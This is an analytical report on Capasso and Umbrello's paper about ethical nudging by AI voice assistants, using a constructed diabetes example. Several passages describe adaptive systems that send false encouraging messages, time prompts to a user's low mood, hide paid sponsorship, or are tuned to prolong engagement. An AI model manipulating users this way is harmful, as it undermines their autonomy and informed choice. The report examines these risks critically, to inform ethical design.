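# Capasso and Umbrello on responsible nudging by AI health assistants

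## The paper and the kind of influence it examines

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are general-purpose products that people mostly ask for music or the weather. In 2019 Amazon announced health functions for Alexa, including prompts that recommend a course of action to a particular user. In *Responsible nudging for social good*, Marianna Capasso and Steven Umbrello (2021) ask how designers can build such assistants so that the prompts avoid harm and also do some good. The article appeared online in November 2021 and in print in 2022, in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy* (volume 25, pages 11 to 22). Capasso and Umbrello propose a procedure called value sensitive design, in which designers start with broad values such as autonomy and fairness, turn them into norms, and turn the norms into technical requirements. They use Alexa as their example.

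Capasso, who was at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa when the article came out, works on the ethics of technology and political philosophy, and Utrecht University lists democracy, discrimination and human freedom among her main subjects. Umbrello, then at Delft University of Technology, now directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a research fellow at the University of Turin, according to 4TU's *Steven Umbrello* profile page. An earlier draft of their paper, *Designing AI Nudging for Social Good* (2021), was meant to examine the ethical issues that arise when a general assistant acquires health functions. The published version focuses more narrowly on personalised health nudges.

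### What counts as a nudge

The term "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Nudge* (2008), they define it as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". The book opens with an imaginary director of school catering who rearranges the dishes without changing the menus and finds that consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein call her a choice architect, meaning someone who designs the setting in which another person chooses. A doctor who describes the available treatments to a patient is also a choice architect.

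The definition excludes commands because they take options away. In 2012 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, tried to ban large sugary drinks and called the ban a nudge. Thaler replied on Twitter that a ban is the opposite of a nudge. Hansen (2016) uses this exchange in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* to show how loosely people apply the word.

A bribe, loosely meaning any payment for compliance, leaves every option open but changes the price. For example, an insurer might pay its members for each week in which they reach a step target. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, excludes subsidies, taxes and fines from nudges for the same reason. But the boundary is a matter of degree. Hansen points out that Sunstein has counted a five-cent charge for a plastic bag as a nudge, and asks where between five cents and five dollars the charge stops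 being one.

Plain information is harder to classify. A leaflet that lists the sugar content of common drinks gives readers facts and leaves the reasoning to them. Sunstein counts disclosure, warnings and reminders as nudges, and says that some nudges work because they inform. Hansen objects that if facts and rational persuasion count, it is unclear what was new about nudging. His revised definition limits the word to influences that work through people's biases, habits, routines and cognitive limits, independently of any accompanying facts or arguments. This definition is more useful for health assistants, because a single spoken sentence can both inform and nudge.

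From here on, this report uses a constructed example that does not come from the paper. A person with type 2 diabetes has linked a glucose meter to a voice assistant at home. One evening after dinner, the assistant tells them that their evening readings have risen over the past two weeks and suggests a walk. The news about the readings is information. The choice architecture consists of the timing, the order (a worry first, then a remedy), and the suggestion of a walk rather than a smaller dinner or a call to the clinic. The person can stay on the sofa without penalty, so the suggestion meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge.

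Capasso and Umbrello adopt that definition but add that nudging brings out beneficial behaviour and steers people towards acts "deemed to be good for them". The original wording doesn't require this. Thaler and Sunstein use a separate term, libertarian paternalism, for steering people to make them better off "as judged by themselves", and Hansen remarks that supermarkets, which are said to nudge all day, can hardly count as libertarian paternalists. If the assistant in the example had suggested a snack from its maker's online shop, that would also have been a nudge. It is better to keep benefit out of the definition, because otherwise a company could not, by definition, nudge people against their own interests, which is one of Capasso and Umbrello's concerns.

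### From a fixed prompt to a feedback loop

A digital nudge is a nudge delivered through the design of a user interface. On a screen, the designer can use preset options, the order of a list, or a reminder. With a voice assistant, the designer can choose what it mentions first, how many alternatives it reads out, and when it speaks. Capasso and Umbrello hold that digital nudges work on the same principles as nudges in the cafeteria but are more versatile. A cafeteria has one layout for every child, whereas a software team can give each user a different reminder and change it overnight. A digital nudge can also be static, such as a spoken reminder to "check your glucose" that every user hears at seven each evening.

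The larger change comes when the prompt starts to depend on what the person did last time. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for this: a data-driven nudge that keeps adjusting itself to the person it targets. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump treats all vehicles alike and slows the ambulance along with the speeding car. Google Maps leaves drivers equally free to do as they like, but when a driver misses a turn it works out new guidance from the car's new position and live traffic data. In the diabetes example the loop would run like this:

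1. The software collects data, such as glucose readings, step counts, the time of day and the person's replies to earlier prompts.
2. A model predicts which prompt, at which hour, is most likely to get this person walking.
3. The system chooses a prompt and the assistant speaks it.
4. The system records the response: a twenty-minute walk, or silence, or "not now".
5. It adjusts the next prompt. After three refusals at eight o'clock it might try half past six, with different wording.

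Yeung adds that the loop reshapes a person's choices in three ways. The person's own behaviour changes what they hear next. Data also flow back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for other purposes. Trends across all users shape the prompts each person receives, so the person with diabetes may get new wording because it worked on thousands of other users.

Researchers have built medical versions of this loop. Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues (2017), in *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, gave 27 sedentary patients with type 2 diabetes a phone app that measured their walking. Each morning, software chose whether to send the 20 patients in the treatment group a reproach, praise for progress towards their own goal, praise for doing better than other people, or no message. The software followed a fixed policy at first. Later, a model made the choice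 based on the patient's age, gender, recent activity and message history. It favoured the more promising options but sometimes chose the others to gather data on them. The next day's activity became training data. Patients in this group walked more and faster as the study went on, while the seven in the control group, who got only a weekly reminder, did not.

Yom-Tov and colleagues write that the messages in their study "did not necessarily reflect reality". Some patients were told that they were exercising more than the average person in their group, although there were no groups. The largest increases in activity followed this message. Step counts don't show whether a message was true, so a system that learns only from them will use whichever messages work, unless its designers rule out the false ones.

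A larger trial gives a better idea of what adapting the messages contributes. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed data from 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. One group received daily texts whose type and timing an algorithm selected, a second received random texts from the same bank, and a third got only a weekly question about mood. Daily steps rose by 19 percent in the first group, or about 600 steps on a base of 3,200, against 1.6 percent in the second and 3.9 percent in the third. Since the first two groups drew on the same texts, the difference between them should come from the selection, though some of the gain may simply reflect more messages. The algorithm withheld the feedback message 6 percent of the time, while the random procedure withheld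 it 19.5 percent of the time.

Whether such systems count as hypernudges, to use Yeung's word, depends on how strictly one defines the term. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that personalisation alone is not enough. The counterexample is a programme that texted American high-school students about their financial aid forms, with different messages for those who had not started, were halfway through or had finished. The texts were personal, but they changed slowly and responded to a single fact. Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback and is distinguished by the speed and variety of its data. On this view, the two walking programmes are among the slower systems because they adjusted only once a day. A kitchen device that can speak at any hour could adapt much faster.

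Capasso and Umbrello, by contrast, describe the hypernudge as a special kind of nudge. Mills's version fits the diabetes case better. A single suggestion to take a walk looks harmless, but a series of forty, each shaped by which earlier ones got the person to walk, is a different sort of influence. Anyone assessing it would have to look at the whole series.

### Whose idea of better

Capasso and Umbrello's central claim about nudges in general is that they are never neutral. Every nudge carries a judgement, based on the choice architect's values, about what people ought to do. They support this mostly by citing earlier scholars, but the cafeteria story in *Nudge* contains the reasoning. However a school cafeteria director arranges the food, she puts some value first. She could arrange it for the children's health or for profit. She could try to be neutral by arranging it at random, but then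 the children at some schools would eat worse than those at others. She could also try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", but what they pick depends on the arrangement, so there may be no independent choice to reproduce.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) disputes Sunstein's claim that nudges and choice architecture are inevitable. Koralus argues that many choices turn out much the same however they are framed, and that calling every unplanned circumstance "architecture" is like calling uncharted rainforest a garden. This is a fair objection to inevitability, but it does little to weaken Capasso and Umbrello's argument, because they are writing about a manufactured product. Its designers decided that the assistant should comment on evening readings and what it should propose.

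In the diabetes example, values enter mainly at the second step of the loop, where the designers choose what the model will predict. It could be minutes of walking, average glucose, sleep, the person's own satisfaction, or time spent talking to the assistant. Each target would lead to a different "best" prompt from the same data. In both walking studies, the researchers chose physical activity, which is a sensible goal for people with diabetes but still a choice. By that measure, a prompt fails if the patient spends the evening reading to a grandchild instead.

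Thaler and Sunstein reply that the standard should be the chooser's own. Sunstein's favourite example is satellite navigation, which promotes people's agency by helping them get where they want to go. Yeung uses the same technology as the model of a hypernudge. The two accounts largely agree about how the device works, and the driver chose the destination. The person with diabetes who linked a meter to a speaker, however, may never have stated a goal. They may have wanted lower readings whatever it took, or a record to show the doctor. The designers have chosen a goal for them, and whether linking the meter amounts to agreeing to it is a further question about consent.

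Who the designers work for therefore matters. Capasso and Umbrello warn that technology companies, as choice architects, may use measures of value that are independent of their users' goals and sometimes at odds with them. This already happens in ordinary software. Thaler and Sunstein (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, a chapter written with John Balz, contrast a helpful default, such as the standard installation that suits most people, with a self-serving one that signs the user up for promotional email. Yeung's examples are a search engine that puts paid listings at the top and a social network that keeps people logged in so that they see more advertising. Even Sunstein, in defending navigational nudges, sets the condition that we trust those who say they are helping us find our way.

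Suppose the company behind the assistant trains its model to prolong conversations. Prompts that leave the person slightly worried would probably score well, because worried people ask follow-up questions. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. The person could not detect it from any single prompt, since "your evening readings have risen" reads the same whether the system was trained to lower glucose or to lengthen chats.

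Capasso and Umbrello say only that goals may diverge, and they do not estimate how often. Interests can also coincide, since a firm might well keep more customers by making them healthier. They are less cautious about scale, holding that digital health nudges have collective as well as individual effects and that the values behind them therefore need a public justification. In Yeung's comparison, a speed hump acts on one or two cars at a time, while a single algorithmic nudge can reach millions of people at once. A doctor who prefers walks to dietary changes influences the patients of one practice, but the same preference, set as the default target in a widely sold assistant, reaches everyone who has linked a meter. Most of them will not know that anyone chose it.

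## When a health nudge respects autonomy

A person might well accept a goal that someone else chose for them. Whether an assistant respects their autonomy in the way it steers them towards that goal is a separate question. Capasso and Umbrello approach it with an argument that starts from medical ethics and has four steps:

1. Patients have a right to make free and meaningful decisions about their treatment.
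2. People who use an AI system for their health delegate part of that decision-making power to it and keep the rest.
3. Hypernudges, together with uses of data that the company does not disclose, can erode the part they keep.
4. So informed consent and openness are often not enough to protect a user's freedom to choose.

The right to decide is a standard principle of bioethics. The point about delegation comes from Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2018). Delegation is not a loss in itself, since someone who lets the assistant track their readings may have more attention left for the decisions they care about. Capasso and Umbrello cite a pilot in Staffordshire in which patients using Alexa reportedly felt more independent.

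The argument depends most on the claim about erosion, which has the least support. Capasso and Umbrello write that Amazon can monitor users' routines without explicit informed consent, citing a 2019 newspaper report that its employees listened to Alexa recordings. They infer that Amazon could also use the data for marketing. This is evidence that people lose control of their data, which is different from losing control of their treatment. A company could protect patients' data perfectly and still steer their treatment decisions. Capasso and Umbrello rely on Yeung's account of hypernudges for their claim about steering.

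Capasso and Umbrello do not spell out why consent falls short, but one possible reason is the feedback loop. The person with diabetes agreed to "personalised suggestions" when they linked the meter, before anyone, including the company, knew which prompts the system would end up using. By the tenth week, the system may be mentioning the readings just before dinner because that works best on this person, a tactic the company could not have described when the person agreed.

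Thaler and Sunstein borrow a "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls, which forbids governments and other groups from adopting policies they could not defend in public. A paragraph in the preprint Umbrello posted in September 2021 explains the principle and raises two objections: monitoring often happens without explicit consent, and the agencies that nudge people defend it openly with little or no concern. The published article drops that paragraph but still calls the principle insufficient, without explaining it. The second objection is stronger. A company would readily announce that it encourages people with diabetes to walk, but they would not learn from the announcement which prompts its model had picked or why.

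The preprint also states that consent and publicity "are not sufficient" in cases that involve hypernudges, while the published article states that they are "often not sufficient". Adding "often" makes the claim easier to defend, since someone who asks for a daily reminder and gets exactly that has surely consented to it. But Capasso and Umbrello don't say when consent is enough.

### Why the public has a say

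Each user consents individually, but Capasso and Umbrello argue that health nudging concerns society as well as the company and the user. They think individual health data should stay private but are also public in a sense, because collecting and using them in AI systems affects everyone. Similarly, they want societies to treat health itself as a public good. Both claims support their demand for a public justification of nudges. They add that control over health data should be democratic, meaning open to discussion and challenge.

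The weak point is the step from public effects to public goods. Economists call a good public when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Herd immunity meets this definition, but tetanus vaccination does not, because tetanus does not spread between people and each injection protects only the person who receives it. A tetanus programme still improves the health of the population, and Savić (2025), in *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, uses it to show that a measure can have population-wide effects without producing a public good.

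Type 2 diabetes resembles tetanus in that one person's precautions don't protect anyone else. An evening walk, for example, lowers only the walker's glucose. Treatment is not a public good either, since a clinic can turn people away and two patients can't use the same appointment. Health data come closer, because any number of researchers can use the same readings, but the company that holds them can deny everyone else access.

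Capasso and Umbrello acknowledge criticism of public-good accounts of public health, citing a 2020 article by Justin Bernstein and Pierce Randall, but they do not answer it. Bernstein and Randall were criticizing a narrower view than Capasso and Umbrello's, that public health consists in providing health-related public goods. Anomaly (2021) defends this narrower view in *What is public health?* Savić reports Bernstein and Randall's objection that sanitation and water treatment are classic public health measures with no discernible link to medicine. According to Anomaly, they also find the idea of a "health-related" public good too vague to be useful. Capasso and Umbrello are open to the same objection, because they use "public" for health, access to care, and data without distinguishing them. The label "public good" may also be of little use, because Anomaly concedes that a government can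 turn virtually any private good into a public one by fiat.

The philosopher Richard Dees's work allows a more charitable reading of Capasso and Umbrello. Dees defines public health by "normative public goods", which are goods that people ought to treat as if they were public. Capasso and Umbrello write that access to care "should" be open to all, which fits this reading. But the claim that health is a public good would then be a moral conclusion, and they would need a further argument for it, perhaps from fairness.

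Capasso and Umbrello could also do without the claim that health is a public good. They cite Prainsack (2020), *The value of healthcare data*, on the public nature of health data, but Prainsack judges each use of data by its "public value". A use has public value if it plausibly brings clear benefits to some people or to society and does nobody significant and undue harm. One of Prainsack's examples is an insulin pump that a patient controls with a phone app. The company that owns the app's data can combine them with the patient's location and activity, and use the patterns to predict what other patients will do. One patient's consent cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because the predictions concern people who have not consented. The use therefore needs a public justification whether or not health is a public good. Prainsack is also more sceptical than Capasso and Umbrello about using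 health data for nudging, and holds that its public value is unclear from the outset.

### Four tests for domination

Capasso and Umbrello say what is often not enough to make a nudge acceptable, but they do not list conditions it must meet. One of the norms they adopt, respect for a user's right to ignore or modify an intervention, comes closest to a condition. Capasso gives an explicit test in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, a chapter she wrote without Umbrello.

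Capasso builds on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination. In Pettit's theory, one party dominates another by holding a power to interfere in the other's choices that the other does not control. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. The theory also allows for interference without domination, when the people on the receiving end control it. So for Capasso a manipulative nudge is not automatically a dominating one. She also rejects the common view that transparency is what separates acceptable nudges from manipulation. On her account, a digital nudge dominates a person if at least one of these things is true:

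1. It does not track the person's interests.
2. It distorts options that the person values.
3. It exposes the person to misrepresentation that they do not control.
4. It leaves the person no way to check and resist the influence.

Capasso gives fraud and discrimination as examples of nudges that work against people's interests. Distortion matters most in choices that are significant in social life, and she warns that nudges can harm vulnerable groups, such as people with eating disorders. She also discusses countries that presume consent to organ donation unless a person opts out. Pettit holds that this default does not distort anyone's options, while Capasso cautions that other defaults may. Leaving out a relevant fact or passing off a private interest as the common good can count as misrepresentation, even without a lie. For her, the possibility of resistance depends on whether people can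 detect a nudge, contest it, and get an answer.

The list does not fit Pettit's theory perfectly. Suppose the assistant keeps suggesting walks to someone who would rather rest but can switch the suggestions off with a word. The nudge fails the first test as written because it does not track the person's interests. Yet the person controls it, and on Pettit's theory controlled interference is not domination. Capasso's gloss on that test, "inherently hostile", suggests she means something worse than a bad guess. Elsewhere in the chapter she gives a stricter definition, on which digital manipulation dominates when it affects socially significant choices and is neither suitably justified and transparent nor under democratic control. A trivial nudge with no off switch would count as domination under the list but not under this definition.

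### Four versions of the evening prompt

Suppose the person with diabetes asked for the reminder. The assistant gives the two-week trend, reminds them that they asked for walk suggestions when their readings rose, and tells them how to change or stop the suggestions. The goal is their own, the information is true, and they can still choose a smaller dinner or call the clinic as easily as before. This version passes all four tests if the stop command works.

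If a pharmacy chain pays the company to suggest a route that ends at one of its shops, the walk may still lower the person's glucose, so the prompt could still track their interests. But it misrepresents the situation by presenting an advertisement as health advice, and the person can't object to a sponsorship they don't know about. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024) describe a similar risk in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*. A health recommender might regularly propose a well-known brand of over-the-counter medicine when a cheaper, less publicised one exists. When they wrote, users had no way to ask such systems why a recommendation had appeared.

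A prompt timed to low mood is a harder case. Suppose the system has found that the person agrees more readily when they sound dejected, so it waits for those evenings. The wording is the same as in the open reminder. Whether the timing counts as misrepresentation depends on how broadly one defines that term. Capasso defines it broadly, as changing how options appear in a way that leaves people unsure how and why someone made the change. The prompt more clearly fails the test of whether the person can resist it, because someone who doesn't know that their mood triggers the prompt can't tell the assistant to stop using it. If the company disclosed the timing and let the person turn it off, most of Capasso's objection would no longer apply.

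Finally, a benevolent system could pass the first three tests by pursuing the person's own goals, never misleading them, and coming with a full public account of how it works. It would still fail the fourth if it had no settings, the company took no complaints, and no outside body could make the company change it. Capasso accepts that result, writing that a benevolent manipulator still has the power to manipulate and that people can be unfree even when they know exactly what is going on.

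### Two rival accounts of manipulation

Other philosophers look at the act of influence rather than the power behind it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. By this standard a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. They argue that manipulation does harm even when it is well meant, because someone manipulated into better habits no longer understands why they act as they do. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm.

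Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of Klenk's examples, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though there was nothing secret about what he was doing. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would cease to be manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it, which makes its existence depend on the victim's alertness. In Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows them the reasons they may have for doing it. Klenk applies this to the push messages of the meditation app Headspace. If the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate, because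 the aim was engagement, the messages are manipulative. (At this point Klenk's text has the answers the wrong way round, but the definition settles it.)

Applied to the evening prompt, the three accounts give different results:

| Version of the prompt | Domination (four tests) | Hidden exploitation | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open reminder | Acceptable | Not manipulative | Depends on why the designers chose it |
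| Hidden sponsor | Dominating | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness, such as habitual trust | Manipulative if chosen only to bring in customers |
| Timed to low mood | Dominating if the person cannot detect or stop it | Manipulative | Manipulative if chosen only because it works |
| Benevolent, no appeal | Dominating | Not manipulative | Not manipulative if chosen to show the person their reasons |

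Susser and colleagues are most confident about low mood. They describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people with suspected depression only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst, and they would condemn this as manipulative. They would not call the benevolent system manipulative, since it hides nothing. Only Capasso objects to that system, because only she treats a power as a problem even when nobody has misused it.

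The three accounts also differ over the open reminder, but in another way. If a model chose the reminder's wording purely because it produces the most walking, Klenk would have to call the reminder manipulative, even if it was truthful. The same goes for most prompts from a loop that learns only from step counts, unless its designers first limit it to messages that give people a reason to walk. Klenk does not treat all manipulation as wrong, so this verdict is less harsh than it sounds. Parents of small children, for example, manipulate them constantly. Klenk's question may be the most useful of the three for a company that wants to check its own product, because its engineers know what they trained the model to achieve but can only guess what each user has noticed.

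### Can the person just say no?

Defenders of nudging reply that a nudge is by definition easy to avoid, and that if the person with diabetes can refuse it without effort or penalty, the decision is still theirs. They add that advice from a friend influences people too, and nobody thinks it takes away their autonomy.

This defence works for the open reminder. It is much weaker for the hidden sponsor, because the person can refuse the walk but cannot refuse a sponsorship they do not know about. The defence also treats each prompt as a separate event, although the feedback loop uses every refusal to adjust how the assistant asks next time, and someone who did that would stop seeming like a friend.

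Capasso would add that freedom takes more than open options. She borrows an image from Pettit, in which a free person needs open doors and needs to know that no doorkeeper can close or hide one without facing significant consequences. The defender can reply that the person is free to unplug the speaker, which ends the company's power over them. That reply is good while the assistant is a convenience, but it weakens as more of the person's care depends on the device, for instance if their clinic comes to rely on it for glucose readings.

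Capasso leaves open how much control would be enough. She admits at the end of the chapter that she has not worked out which forms of control preserve freedom, or explored in detail how nudges might support democratic protection. She does, however, prefer contestation to consent as the basis of legitimacy, suggest a regulatory body to oversee such systems, and mention watchdogs, ombudsmen and courts where people can bring challenges. In a note on government, she also cites Pettit's condition that people's influence must not depend on the willingness of those in power to cooperate. If the same condition applies to companies, an off switch that the maker can remove in the next software update would not be enough. But Capasso does not say whether a legally protected switch would be enough, or whether users would also need a say in the system's aims.

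## From values to design requirements

Capasso's four tests are for judging a prompt that already exists, whereas value sensitive design is meant to guide designers before they build one. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington pioneered the method in the 1990s. Its premise is that technology is not neutral, because a device's design makes some values easier to realise than others.

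The method combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the product will affect, write working definitions of the values at stake, and look for likely conflicts between them. They consider users and indirect stakeholders, who in the diabetes example might include a partner who overhears the readings at dinner and a nurse who takes worried phone calls. In the empirical investigation, designers study these people's circumstances, find out what they value, and revise the definitions. They might learn that the user thinks of the evening as time off from the illness. In the technical investigation, they examine how the product's architecture helps or hinders the values. For example, a speaker that can't tell voices apart will read out a glucose level to whoever is in the kitchen. According to *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, designers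 should also keep their own values apart from those of stakeholders.

The empirical work can change a design considerably. In *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, Auliya, Kudina and colleagues (2026) used the method to explore tools for voters whom political campaigns target individually. They expected that it might be enough to obscure people's social media data so that the campaigns' AI infers the wrong preferences. After interviewing twenty citizens and four political actors about Indonesia's 2024 elections, they concluded that privacy had to be combined with measures such as education, self-reflection and access to diverse information. Capasso and Umbrello suggest interviews as a tool but report none, and they illustrate the method without testing it on users.

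### The values hierarchy

An engineer can't build "autonomy" directly, so the philosopher Ibo van de Poel devised the values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm prescribes or limits action in a particular context, and a design requirement is specific enough to build.

Design requirements depend on how designers understand the value they start from. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows this with privacy in an e-health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can change their minds. If it means that information should go only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must find out those expectations beforehand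 and build them into the app.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement is for. This check is important because, as Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, the steps down are not logical deductions. The definition of privacy, for example, does not entail a particular deletion date. Someone has to judge that the requirement serves the value, and others can dispute that judgment.

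### Three sources of values

Capasso and Umbrello adopt the three sources of values for AI systems proposed in Umbrello and van de Poel's *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021). One is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which they treat as the best available estimate of what benefits everyone. They link Alexa to the goal of healthy lives at all ages, specifically target 3.8, universal health coverage. This target is a loose fit for a nudge, since suggesting a walk doesn't give anyone access to health care. Target 3.4, which calls for fewer early deaths from non-communicable diseases, would suit the diabetes example better.

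The European Commission's expert group on AI supplies four more values: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Harm includes needless worry, unnecessary appointments and breaches of privacy. Fairness covers discrimination and the sharing of benefits, and Capasso and Umbrello warn that voice assistants may widen the gap between people who can and can't afford them. Explicability means that people can understand the system and that someone is accountable for it.

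The remaining values come from stakeholders in the particular setting. Capasso and Umbrello suggest companionship, since some patients use Alexa to relieve loneliness. But a company that trains its assistant to prolong conversations could also claim to serve companionship. Van de Poel holds that designers should ask whether there are good reasons to pursue stakeholders' values rather than simply accept them.

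Umbrello and van de Poel hold that designers should promote the UN goals as far as they can, while the four European values set minimum conditions that any acceptable design must meet. Capasso and Umbrello are less consistent, introducing the four as values to respect and then describing them as values to promote. A designer who treats autonomy as one more value to promote might trade some of it for lower glucose, whereas treating it as a minimum condition rules out any prompt that violates it, no matter how much extra walking results.

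### The seven norms

Capasso and Umbrello take the norms in the middle layer from seven factors for socially good AI. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues formulated these factors in *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020) after analysing 27 projects, and gave designers an instruction for each one. The right-hand column shows which European values Capasso and Umbrello attach to each norm.

| Norm | In plain words | European value |
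|---|---|---|
| 1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test in small steps before wide release | Prevention of harm |
| 2. Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Don't let mere correlations distort interventions; where appropriate, limit what people know about how inputs affect outputs, so that they can't game the system | Fairness |
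| 3. Receiver-contextualised intervention | Design with users, fit interventions to them, and let them ignore or change what the system proposes | Autonomy |
| 4. Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain the system in terms that suit the person, and make its purpose knowable by default | Explicability |
| 5. Privacy protection and data subject consent | Respect the level of consent set for the use of personal data | Autonomy; prevention of harm |
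| 6. Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data, unless they serve inclusion, safety or another ethical purpose | Fairness |
| 7. Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people able to make their own sense of things | Autonomy; explicability |

Floridi and colleagues illustrate the last norm with software that reminds people with Alzheimer's disease to take their medication, so that carers can spend their time on empathy and conversation. In the diabetes example, the assistant could report that readings had risen but should leave the person to decide whether the rise reflected a difficult fortnight or an enjoyable holiday.

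Matching norms to values is partly a matter of judgement. Capasso and Umbrello put the safeguards on predictors under fairness, while Floridi and colleagues list them under avoiding harm. Either choice can be defended, since Floridi and colleagues also say that manipulated data can lead to unfair outcomes.

### A prompt that comes back

Norm 3 matters most for nudging. Floridi and colleagues begin with a dilemma: software that never interrupts people can't learn what they prefer, while software that intrudes too much may lead them to abandon it. They name five dimensions that designers should consider:

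1. the individual characteristics of the person who receives the intervention;
2. the way the person and the system coordinate, for example whether a prompt interrupts or waits;
3. the meaning or purpose of the intervention;
4. its overall effects;
5. optionality, meaning that the person can ignore all the advice or ask for an intervention that suits them better.

Floridi and colleagues' main example is software that prompts people with cognitive disabilities to keep to a daily schedule, including taking medication. It intervenes only when the intervention is important, and learns from past responses when to intervene next. If someone declines a prompt, it returns later, so they call the interventions "partially optional". They present this as a reasonable balance, and contrast it with software that suggests patrol routes to wildlife officers. An officer who met an obstacle could ignore the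 suggested route only by disengaging from the application. Floridi and colleagues want users to be able to refuse one piece of advice and still receive better advice later.

The medication software only lets people postpone a prompt, while the norm includes a broader "right to ignore or modify interventions". This limit may be acceptable when someone has forgotten a necessary pill, but it is harder to defend when the prompt is for a walk, which the person with diabetes may have refused for a good reason. The dilemma is as much about effectiveness as autonomy, because part of the worry is that annoyed users will leave. A company could solve that problem by keeping its prompts just below the level of annoyance at which people unplug the speaker. To protect autonomy, designers need to treat the right to refuse as more than a way to retain users.

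### The paper's worked example: fairness

Capasso and Umbrello work through only one hierarchy, which runs from fairness through norms 2 and 6 to six requirements. From the safeguards on predictors they derive these three:

- limit access to changing data after the results have been displayed;
- detect a user's future level of engagement early, using supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples);
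- automate the personalisation of the system after the fact, which they gloss as "system responsiveness".

From situational fairness they derive three more:

- encrypt data between caregiver and care receiver, and replace names with pseudonyms;
- give people a way to correct and erase their data;
- write clear terms of use and integrate them into the interface.

Capasso and Umbrello offer this derivation as an illustration and say that others are possible, but it fails the upward check in several places. Encryption and pseudonyms mainly protect privacy. They can help fairness indirectly, since an insurer can't discriminate based on readings it can't see. But an assistant could encrypt everyone's data perfectly and still misunderstand people with strong accents, or suggest evening walks to people whose streets are unsafe. Norm 6 requires designers to remove an irrelevant variable or its proxy,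 and none of the six design requirements covers this.

An earlier hierarchy may explain the mismatch. Umbrello and van de Poel developed it for a German app for donating health data during the pandemic, starting from the prevention of harm. They placed pseudonyms and clear terms of use under the privacy norm, where they fit well. Under the situational fairness norm, they required the app to avoid data that might produce bias towards lower-income neighbourhoods. The Alexa version moves the privacy measures under fairness and drops the requirement about biased data.

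The requirements on engagement and personalisation raise a more serious problem because, without further limits, they could strengthen the influence that the paper warns about. Designers might fairly use predictions of engagement to notice people whom the assistant serves badly, but Capasso and Umbrello don't state this purpose. A company that wanted longer conversations would build the same predictive model. Automated personalisation is also part of any hypernudge.

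Two of the requirements may also conflict. Suppose the person with diabetes sees a high reading on the display and realises that they had jam on their finger when they took it. The right to correct data allows them to fix the record, but the limit on changes after results appear may prevent this. A designer who notices the conflict could let them add a correction while keeping the original reading.

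### A hierarchy for autonomy

Capasso and Umbrello do not work through autonomy, the value their argument about nudging most needs. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* provides a starting point in its autonomy hierarchy for PHAROS 2.0, a robot that guides older people through exercises at home. The hierarchy leads from autonomy through norms 3, 5 and 7 to requirements such as recognising whether the robot is dealing with a patient or medical staff, letting the receiver override it, and asking for consent in short, transparent voice prompts. These requirements are sensible, but they give a tester no way to tell that the robot had failed.

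The hierarchy below was invented for the diabetes example and does not come from any of these papers. It uses the same three norms and pairs each requirement with a check, in the spirit of norm 1. The time limits are arbitrary, and a real team would set them with users.

| Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Intervention | The assistant suggests walks only after the person has chosen that kind of help | Link a meter to a new account, choose nothing, and confirm that no suggestions follow |
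| 3. Intervention | "Stop" ends walk suggestions until the person turns them on again | Say "stop", install an update, and count the suggestions over 30 days; the total must be zero |
| 3. Intervention | The person can ask for another option, such as a smaller dinner or a message to the clinic | Ask for an alternative to ten different prompts and record whether the assistant offers one |
| 5. Privacy and consent | The assistant uses tone of voice to time prompts only with separate consent, which is off by default | Play cheerful and dejected recordings to matched test accounts and compare when prompts arrive |
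| 5. Privacy and consent | When the person withdraws consent to a type of data, the system stops using it within a day | Withdraw consent for step counts, change the counts, and confirm that the prompts do not respond |
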